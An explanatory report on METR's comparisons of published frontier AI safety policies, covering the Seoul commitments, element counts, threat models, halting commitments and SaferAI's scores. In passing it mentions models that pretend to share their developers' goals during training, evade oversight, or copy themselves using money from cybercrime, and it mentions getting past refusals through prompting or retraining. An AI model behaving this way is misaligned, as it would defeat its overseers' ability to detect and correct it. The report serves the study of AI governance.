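# METR's comparisons of published frontier AI safety policies

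## What are frontier AI safety policies, and which companies have published one?

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which an AI company explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. Many companies call it a safety framework. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced current general-purpose models, and "severe" refers to harms on the scale of a pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023.

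METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, has since tracked these documents. It maintains a public index of them and compares their contents in a report first issued in August 2024 and last updated in December 2025. According to the latest edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have a policy.

### A test, a threshold and a response

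The example of biological weapons, from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), illustrates the reasoning behind the policies. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today. Most people lack that training, but a language model that guided them through the laboratory work would partly make up for that.

A company with a policy decides in advance on a capability threshold, the level of ability that would be too dangerous to handle with its present safeguards. In the version of its policy that METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. The company then tests its models for that ability.

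According to METR, a company whose model crosses the threshold needs two protections. It must prevent users inside and outside the company from getting the model's help with a weapon, by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or restricting access. It must also prevent theft of the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without those safeguards. A company that cannot prevent misuse does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

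METR's proposal asked a company to specify which observations would show that continuing was unsafe, which protections it needed, how it would test, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. For the most extreme abilities, such as the ability to cause human extinction, the proposal allowed for an indefinite pause. METR has since divided the contents of the policies into nine "common elements".

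People who think advanced AI is extremely dangerous and people who think such worries are premature can both accept the scheme, because development stops only if tests find warning signs. The scheme therefore depends on the tests, and METR acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. METR also describes the policies as protocols for keeping risk at an "acceptable level", but acknowledges in a footnote to the 2025 comparison that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable.

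### METR's part in the idea

METR has been involved with these policies since at least 2023, when it was ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and was consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published its own account of the idea a week later. The team became a separate nonprofit under its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

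METR writes in its 2025 comparison that it introduced the concept of frontier AI safety policies, but on its *Careers* page it says only that it "helped propose" them. Anthropic's announcement of its 2023 policy supports the stronger claim, crediting ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired Anthropic's approach.

METR also helps companies write these policies. On *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its index page of published policies, METR offers support to AI developers who are considering one and points them to its own example drafts, which it calls illustrative and not recommendations. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, five of the twelve companies whose policies it compares. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free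 model access from the companies.

METR proposed this type of policy, drafts examples, and works with several of the companies that write them, so it has a stake in such policies being taken seriously. That is less of a concern for a list of who has published what, which anyone can check on the companies' websites, than it would be for grades, which METR does not give. METR also acknowledged the policies' limits in 2023, when it said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. It reworded that passage in October 2023 after readers worried that it could be taken to mean the opposite. METR also hoped that third parties would compare and criticise the policies, though it ended up doing much of the comparing itself.

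### What the companies promised in Seoul

For the first eight months, a few companies published policies on their own initiative. Then, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so. In it, the company would explain how it measured the risks of its frontier models, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and how it would keep its models from reaching that point. The signatories also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme circumstances.

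The companies were to set their thresholds by the next summit, in France in early 2025, with advice from governments and others where appropriate. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the agreement as a commitment to draw "red lines". The promises were voluntary. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them, and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

Three of the sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of the comparison, is based entirely on their policies.

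The list of signatories grew once. The UK government added further organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The four additions, which brought the total to twenty, were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025), a news service on regulation.

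The approaching deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February, according to a copy of METR's index in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. METR posted the index on 8 February. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the next full edition of the comparison, came out in March and covered twelve policies, up from three in August 2024. One of the twelve, xAI's, was still a draft. The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies, with xAI's policy no longer in draft and newer versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

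### The tally at the end of 2025

On 6 December 2025 METR's index accounted for all twenty signatories. The table divides them by when they signed.

| Status in METR's index, 6 December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | 12 |
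| No safety framework yet | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax | 6 |
| Mentioned separately | IBM, Samsung | None | 2 |

METR's reason for the six is that they had agreed to the commitments but had not yet published a framework. Four of them had by then missed the Paris deadline by about ten months. The other two, 01.AI and Minimax, had signed only days before the summit, so the deadline is harder to hold against them. The six include all three Chinese signatories, as well as Mistral AI, which is French, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which is in the United Arab Emirates. G42, which did publish a framework, is also based there.

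METR left IBM and Samsung off its main list, although both had published documents on AI governance or safety. It excluded IBM because the company had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks. METR notes only that Samsung had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework". It does not give a reason for excluding Samsung, but presumably the framework covers AI running on phones and appliances rather than frontier models.

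METR states on the index that listing the documents "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance", and that it hopes to make them easier to compare and critique.

### Why the total depends on the definition

METR's count of twelve is reasonable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, also assessed twelve. The count depends on what a document must contain to qualify, so a stricter or looser standard would change it.

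METR is somewhat loose about what counts as a published frontier safety policy. Its index lists IBM and Samsung separately from the companies that have published one, but a footnote to its comparison says the two published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. Counting these two brings the total to fourteen companies.

Counting the companies on an older UK government list would raise the figure further. Around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the government gathered links to the AI safety policies of seven companies, including Inflection, which METR lists as having no framework. Both can be right, because the government was collecting statements of safety practice in general, while METR looks for a plan to evaluate and manage severe risks. Of the seven companies, only Anthropic had by then published a policy of the kind METR now counts. OpenAI published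 its first version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and the others did so later or not at all.

A stricter definition would require a policy to name a dangerous level of ability and tie safeguards to it, as in the bioweapons case. In December 2025, METR found such capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Cohere's is one of the three without them. Its framework focuses on risks to business customers, such as malware and discriminatory or insecure outputs, and it is not obvious why it should qualify as a frontier AI safety policy when Samsung's document does not. In METR's defense, Cohere presented its document as a framework for frontier models, and an index meant to invite criticism should arguably include doubtful cases. Still, the same twenty companies have nine, twelve or fourteen policies depending on the definition, and a writer who quotes one of these numbers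 should say which definition it uses.

A company may also have a framework that it has not published. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires signatories to show regulators their full framework, but to publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risks.

### Changes during 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each since published a second framework alongside their existing policy. Both were already among METR's twelve companies in December 2025, so the new frameworks don't add to that total.

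The number of documents has grown and no longer roughly matches the number of companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and Anthropic responded with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than adapting its existing policy. By 20 March 2026, METR had listed it alongside Anthropic's main policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on 29 May 2026, which maps its safety practices onto SB 53 and the Code of Practice, according to a news item from Aesop Academy (2026). Microsoft's February 2025 policy is a different document with the same title.

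Anthropic's main policy has changed the most. METR compared version 2.2 in December 2025. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite, and it made three more revisions by the end of May. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. METR's index, now titled *Published company policies*, has followed these changes with some delay. A copy from June 2026 shows version 3.1, although version 3.3 had been in force since 26 May. By November 2026 the index was up to date, listing version 3.4 and all eight earlier versions.

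The rewrite affects the simple case that this kind of policy began with. The old version committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of others from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, and since version 3.1 it has made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

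METR anticipated the problem in its 2023 proposal, which allowed a company to keep scaling if the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR has not published a new edition of its comparison since 9 December 2025, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's current text would still earn the same entries.

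## How does METR compare the policies, and what did it count?

METR lists a policy under one of nine common elements when it finds a passage in the policy that fits. It defines each element in a sentence, lists the policies that contain it, and quotes each one, usually with a page number, so readers can check the entries themselves. Under evaluation timing, for instance, it quotes the South Korean company Naver, which aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold.

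METR calls the result "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says it does not represent METR's recommendations. METR states no rule for how much a company must write to get an entry, so a single sentence can count as much as several pages of procedure.

### Where the elements come from

In August 2024 METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and identified the elements they shared. Once nine more companies had published policies, METR checked whether these had the same elements. Because the elements came from the first three policies, those three were almost certain to have all of them, and they do in both later editions. The informative results are those for the other nine companies.

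The list of elements cannot record a feature that the newer policies share but the first three lack. METR mentions in its introduction that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains as well as catastrophic ones, and that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, but the list has no place for either difference. The list is also not wholly independent of METR's own views, because METR's ideas had inspired Anthropic's policy, one of the original three.

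The twelve policies may also have similar headings because they follow a shared template. Most of the later companies published theirs after signing the Seoul commitments, and in 2024 METR presented its components as elaborating on those same commitments.

### The four editions

METR published the first edition on 29 August 2024. It had eight components: covered threat models, model weight security, deployment mitigations, conditions for halting development and deployment, capability elicitation, evaluation timing, accountability, and updating.

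The November 2024 edition kept the same companies and components as the August one but quoted the new version of Anthropic's policy, which the company had rewritten in October. In August, METR had written that language models were not substantially more helpful with biological weapons than a search engine. The November edition replaced that comparison with OpenAI's finding that two new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats, which OpenAI rated as a medium risk.

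The comparison took its present form in March 2025, when it expanded to cover twelve companies. METR added a table showing which policies contained each element. It renamed "covered threat models" as "capability thresholds", keeping almost the same definition, and put the threat models in a second table. It also split the halting conditions into two elements, one for deployment and one for development, which brought the number of elements to nine.

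The December 2025 edition, still the latest, keeps this structure but uses newer policies from four of the companies. Its main addition is related passages from California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes alongside those from the companies' policies. The Code has something relevant to every element, but METR quotes nothing from SB 53 under halting development or capability elicitation.

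METR warns against treating a gap between a policy and a legal requirement as a violation. METR may have overlooked a passage, the law may not cover the company or may not yet be in force, or the company may keep separate compliance documents.

### The nine elements and their counts

The table gives the number of policies, out of twelve, in which METR found each element.

| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
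|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new protections | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, and safeguards in the model, to prevent misuse | 11 | 12 | None |
| Halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous abilities emerge before adequate protections are ready | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
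| Halting development | A commitment to stop developing a model in the same situation | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | An intention to bring out a model's full abilities in testing | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often the company will test: before deployment, during training and afterwards | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
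| Accountability | Oversight, inside and outside the company, of whether it follows the policy | 10 | 12 | None |
| Updating | An intention to revise the policy periodically | 12 | 12 | None |

METR separates halting deployment from halting development because keeping a model from users does not protect its weights from theft. METR adds that developers can detect and address some problems only during training, such as a model that pretends to share their goals.

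In December, eleven companies had at least one of the two halting conditions, and only Cohere had neither. But only six had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Someone who writes that companies have promised to "halt" could fairly cite eleven, six, or the eight or nine in the table, and needs to specify what the companies would halt.

Capability elicitation has the lowest count. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may look harmless in a test, even if someone could get past the refusals with a clever prompt or by retraining a stolen copy. In elicitation, testers try to find out what the model can do, for example by retraining it not to refuse and giving it tools such as web search or the ability to run code. A company that skips this could have sensible thresholds and still fail to notice that a model had crossed one. The four Seoul commitments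 that METR quoted in 2024 do not mention elicitation, which may partly explain why five of the policies have nothing that METR counts as elicitation.

The full marks for accountability deserve some caution, because METR defines the element as involving both internal and external oversight, but the passage it quotes from Naver describes only the company's own working groups and board. METR seems to have accepted internal oversight as enough. But it also notes that some companies may cover parts of accountability in separate policies, so these passages may understate what a company does.

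### Adding up the entries

Twelve companies and nine elements make 108 cells. METR does not total the filled cells, but its counts add up to 84 in March 2025 and 89 in December.

In December, the six companies with both halting conditions had all nine elements. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. The elements came from three of the companies' policies. The other nine companies together had 57 out of a possible 81 in March and 62 in December.

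These totals are a poor way to score the policies because they count an intention to update a policy the same as a commitment to stop training a dangerous model. Nothing in METR's method supports weighting them equally. Cohere's low total also partly reflects its framework's focus on business customers.

### Did the policies change, or did METR read them differently?

The number of filled cells rose from 84 to 89 between the two editions. Six cells went from empty to filled, and one went from filled to empty. Most of the rise appears to come from METR reading unchanged documents differently the second time.

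Cohere gained an entry for deployment mitigations in the December edition, where METR quotes a page on which Cohere lists blocklists, safety classifiers and human review of outputs. METR apparently used the same Cohere document in March, because in both editions Cohere calls it the "first published version", and the passages that appear in both have the same wording and page numbers.

METR added Meta to the companies whose policies it counts as covering evaluation timing, based on a passage about running initial tests on a "first checkpoint", a saved copy of a model from partway through its development. Part of the passage comes from page 17, which METR had already quoted in March under capability elicitation. Meta, too, still describes its framework as the first iteration.

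Nvidia gained two entries. For halting development, METR quotes Nvidia's mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". For accountability, it quotes Nvidia's description of risk management teams with the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches. The Nvidia passages that appear in both editions again have the same wording and page numbers.

METR does not explain these four additions. Presumably it missed the passages in March, or saw them then and later decided they were enough.

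xAI is different, because it had replaced its draft with a finished framework. In the draft, xAI left its thresholds as "X%", with example figures beside them. In the finished version it set actual limits. To be deployed, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. METR counts these limits as a condition for halting deployment.

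METR also gave xAI an entry for accountability, quoting its plans to assign "risk owners" and its whistleblower protections. The March edition includes no passage on accountability from xAI's draft, so it is unclear whether xAI added this material later or METR had left it out.

xAI also lost an entry. In the draft it had stated an intention to test future models before public deployment, which METR counted under evaluation timing. METR quotes no such sentence from the finished framework. The loss is a little odd, since a company that deploys a model only if it meets a benchmark presumably has to run the benchmark first. But METR defines this element as concrete timelines for testing, and a deployment limit does not tell anyone how often the company will test.

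xAI's new document therefore accounts for at most one of the five additional entries, two gained and one lost. The other four come from Cohere, Meta and Nvidia. If METR had read those companies' documents in March as it did in December, the totals would have been 88 and 89. Meta's place among the companies with all nine elements is also a result of the rereading.

Eight of the twelve policies appear to be the same in both editions, so METR's second reading of them gives some idea of how much to trust an empty cell. In March METR left 20 of these policies' 72 cells empty, and in December it filled four of those 20. It kept all 52 existing entries. Each entry comes with a quotation that anyone can check, but an empty cell means only that METR found nothing it considered sufficient. A claim that a company lacks an element should therefore be checked against the policy itself.

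A company can also strengthen or weaken a commitment without changing the count, because the table records only whether the commitment exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all 27 of their entries in both editions, although between editions OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote the passages on halting that METR quotes.

### Which dangers the policies cover

A capability threshold depends on a threat model, which is a plausible account of how an AI system could lead to catastrophic harm. METR finds that the three most common threat models are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automated research is a concern because AI abilities could then grow faster than developers' capacity to oversee them.

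The table below combines METR's March 2025 summary with the passages METR quoted in December. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | CBRN | Under investigation | Yes | None |
| Cohere | None | Malware | No | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
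| G42 | Biological | Yes | No | None |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation, misalignment |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Autonomous replication |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | Only as a factor in testing | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy more generally |
| Naver | Biochemical, as an example of misuse | No | No | Loss of control |
| Nvidia | CBRN | Yes | No | Persuasion and manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale |
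| OpenAI | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Under study, including nuclear weapons and autonomous replication |
| xAI | CBRN, with a threshold for biology and chemistry questions | Yes | No | Loss of control |

Eleven of the twelve policies cover some kind of weapon of mass destruction. Nine fully cover cyberattacks. That count excludes Cohere, whose concern with malware is narrower, and Anthropic, which listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no threshold in the policy METR compared. Only six policies treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right. Meta instead considers it when testing for other dangers, since a model that can do AI research might be used to improve its own abilities.

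The companies agree most about people misusing a model and much less about a model causing harm on its own. Naver and xAI write about losing control of AI systems in general. Magic describes a model that could support itself through cybercrime and use the money to copy itself. Google DeepMind looks for reasoning abilities that would let a model evade basic oversight and undermine human control, but it calls this approach exploratory.

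OpenAI's policy covered persuasion before its 2025 revision, but METR quotes no such category from the revised version. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation that year, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI also moved autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of abilities it is still researching.

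METR grades the policies' coverage of threat models more finely than that of the nine elements. It distinguishes the dangers that Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies fully cover from Anthropic's work on cyberattacks and OpenAI's research list, but its table of elements has no intermediate category for a tentative or partial commitment.

The passages from the Code of Practice provide an outside point of comparison for the policies. The Code requires its signatories to consider four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind covers all four in the policy that METR compared. The companies most often leave out manipulation, which only Google DeepMind and Nvidia include.

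## How specific are the published commitments?

METR's table shows only that a commitment exists, not whether it is precise enough for an outsider to tell if the company has kept it. Even a precise commitment may be inadequate, because a company could keep it fully and still leave the risk too high. Adequacy is hard to judge while there is no consensus on how much risk is acceptable. Precision is easier to judge because METR prints the policy passages side by side. METR does not rate the passages, so the criticisms of their wording below are not METR's.

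The passages are those in the December 2025 edition, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

### Thresholds with and without numbers

xAI's deployment limits are the most exact: an answer rate below one in twenty on restricted biology and chemistry questions, and a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

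xAI's numerical limits are precise but lenient. A model that lied in 49 of 100 test cases would pass. This is xAI's only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model, although it plans to add more. Outsiders also cannot easily check the limit on biology and chemistry, because xAI uses an internal set of questions.

Both limits measure a model's behaviour, not its capability. A model could be able to explain how to make a pathogen and still pass because it usually refuses, which is the problem that capability elicitation is meant to solve. xAI's draft included capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues report that xAI removed them from the final version.

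In xAI's defence, a refusal rate is sensible to measure before a release, and hardly any other company commits to one. Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, and give a refusal rate above 99% as an example of one. xAI's limit appears to be such a standard, though with a lower threshold of 95%.

Magic, which builds coding models, instead uses a number to decide when it must start looking for dangerous capabilities. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. However, programming skill is a poor guide to whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Magic can also raise the threshold with its board's approval.

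Google DeepMind describes its thresholds without numbers. For cyberattacks, the threshold is a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the threshold for weapons is similar. These descriptions are closer to what people worry about than a score on a programming test. But outsiders cannot tell when a model has reached a threshold unless they know what Google DeepMind counts as severe and how it estimates the expected harm.

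OpenAI comes closer to combining the two in one of its thresholds for AI that improves itself. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would find out only after the acceleration had happened, which it acknowledges by calling the measure a "lagging indicator". It pairs this with an earlier but vaguer sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

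### Promises to stop

Microsoft's halting condition is one of the plainest. If the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices can address the risk. Microsoft still decides what counts as sufficient. Before it releases a model, its executives review a case that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk.

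Naver gets the same entry for halting deployment, although its wording is much weaker. It writes that it "should only deploy" systems whose safeguards have proven effective, then adds that "in theory" there may be special-purpose systems that require guardrails, and that these should not be deployed. Taken literally, the addition rules out any special-purpose system that needs a guardrail, which is almost certainly not what Naver means. Nvidia has an entry for halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause", but that phrase leaves open who would decide that a pause was necessary, and on what evidence.

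METR quotes a passage from OpenAI's policy that says an internal safety group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". On its own, this passage is closer to permission to go ahead than to a promise to stop. Other parts of the policy are firmer. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy models with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and that at the "Critical" level it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that the board can also reverse the leadership's decisions.

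METR lists Google DeepMind under both halting development and halting deployment, and cites the same passage for each. The passage gives examples of when a model's risk is acceptable for further development or deployment, so readers have to infer that Google DeepMind would otherwise stop. In one example, security is adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. A company could meet that standard even if security were poor across the industry.

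Meta's promise to stop development also depends on competitors. It applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, so it would not apply if a rival's model already enabled the scenario. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standard lowers the standard for the rest.

Anthropic had the most detailed halting condition. If it could not protect a model well enough, even with temporary measures, it committed to replacing the deployed model with a less capable one or deleting the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause the training of comparable models until its security was sufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

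### Protecting the weights

Eleven companies have an entry for the security of model weights, but the entries describe quite different things. Amazon lists its methods, including particular encryption standards and hardware tokens for staff. xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, but doesn't say how. Stelling and colleagues scored Amazon's measures at 74%, the highest of the twelve, and xAI's at 0%.

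Google DeepMind uses a security scale from the research organisation RAND, which makes its goals unusually easy to compare. For a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction, Google DeepMind recommends level 2, which RAND intends to stop most opportunistic professional thieves. Protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders starts at level 3. Both companies have an entry in the comparison table, but Anthropic's old standard for a comparable model was stricter, since it covered organised cybercrime, terrorist groups and the company's own employees.

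Meta's security commitment is weaker at its highest risk level, "critical", than at its "high" level. At the "high" level, Meta limits access to a core research team and promises protections against hacking and theft of the model. At the "critical" level, it limits access to a small number of experts but promises those protections only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". There is a case for the technical exception, since no company can promise perfect security. The commercial exception is harder to defend, because it lets Meta use cost to justify weak protection for the models it considers most dangerous.

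### How a policy with every element can score 18%

Stelling and colleagues do grade the policies, in a study for SaferAI last revised in March 2026. They scored each of the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

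The median score was 18%. The table sets the scores beside the number of METR's elements in each policy.

| Company | Elements found by METR, out of nine | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
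| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two measures rank the companies in roughly the same order. No company with a missing element outscores one that has all nine, so the presence counts carry some information. But they are of little use for judging how far the companies have got, because the six policies with all nine elements have scores ranging from 18% to 34%.

Google DeepMind's entry for accountability helps explain the gap. METR fills the cell based on a passage in which the company "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind 12% for governance. They ask for much more under that heading, including a risk committee, an executive in charge of risk, internal and external audits, and board oversight. They also give partial marks, with fewer for "may" than for "will".

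The standard is deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation, so a score of 34% does not amount to a failing grade. A fairer benchmark is the companies' combined best practice. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, according to the study's conclusion, or 54%, according to its summary. Either figure is nearly three times the median.

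### Discretion and undefined risk

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies use discretionary language, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", for major steps like pausing development. Executives usually make the final decision. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, so outsiders cannot judge in advance whether the safeguards will be good enough.

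The companies did even worse on risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, and all twelve scored below 25%. None gives a complete statement of its tolerance, which would combine a severity with a probability, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. xAI defines the harm it is concerned with as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm would make it stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that these frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

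A precise threshold is hard to evaluate when a company hasn't said how much risk it will accept. xAI's limit of one answer in twenty might be strict or reckless, depending on how much harm an answer could do and how many people would ask.

### Commitments that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were working, and in both cases some commitments became weaker. In its February 2025 draft, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version the commitment to outside testing is gone, and xAI "may" notify law enforcement. METR's table gives the opposite impression, because xAI gained its entry for accountability between the same two versions.

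Google DeepMind's revised policy still has all nine elements, but several are less detailed. One threshold for automated AI research used to be a substantial acceleration of progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks when it justifies a deployment.

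Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice, or drop a commitment because it was badly designed. They criticize xAI and Google DeepMind for not clearly explaining their changes, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. They contrast this with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, in which the company gave up a more important promise but explained its reasoning publicly and at length.

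### What the scores leave out

A company may do more or less than its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual report on a model's testing) despite having committed to share evaluation results. The scores also depend on judgement, although several researchers reviewed them. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study discloses this, but it is a reason to treat G42's score with some caution.

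The study's most important limit is that it does not measure adequacy either. A company could score well for defining a threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or commit to an audit but choose a weak auditor. Stelling and colleagues say that judging adequacy would require internal documents and evidence that the safeguards work. Policies score higher for detailed, firm commitments, so the scores are a better guide to precision than METR's counts.

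Other assessors rank the companies differently because they look at different evidence. AI Lab Watch, which considers companies' safety practices more broadly, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release.

### The case for flexible wording

Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. This argument has some merit, because nobody yet knows which test result shows that a model could help a novice build a weapon, and a company that picks a number too early may end up bound to a bad test. xAI and Magic, for example, both have exact figures that are weak measures of how dangerous a model is.

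A second argument is that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out. A company also has a more self-interested reason to keep the wording loose if it faces legal penalties for breaking its own published policy.

Stelling and colleagues say flexible wording may be appropriate if a policy is meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks. They consider the same wording a problem if regulators and the public are supposed to use the policy to hold the company to account, because they cannot enforce a "may" or predict what the company will do. They conclude that the current policies suit the first purpose better than the second, but do not say which purpose should prevail.

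The scientific argument applies better to thresholds and risk tolerances, where good methods may not exist yet, than to governance. In the study, a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score at most 39% on thresholds and risk tolerances and 75% on governance, yet the median governance score is only 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and a company does not need to understand AI better to appoint them. G42 names the four officials on its governance board and promises an annual external audit.

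G42 may find such promises easier to make than the leading developers. Companies outside the top five have the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may face less pressure to put ambitious commitments into practice. Even so, uncertainty about the science does not explain why Google DeepMind stopped naming the councils that review its decisions, though it could explain why the company leaves "severe scale" undefined.

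## How do the comparisons bear on what companies should disclose?

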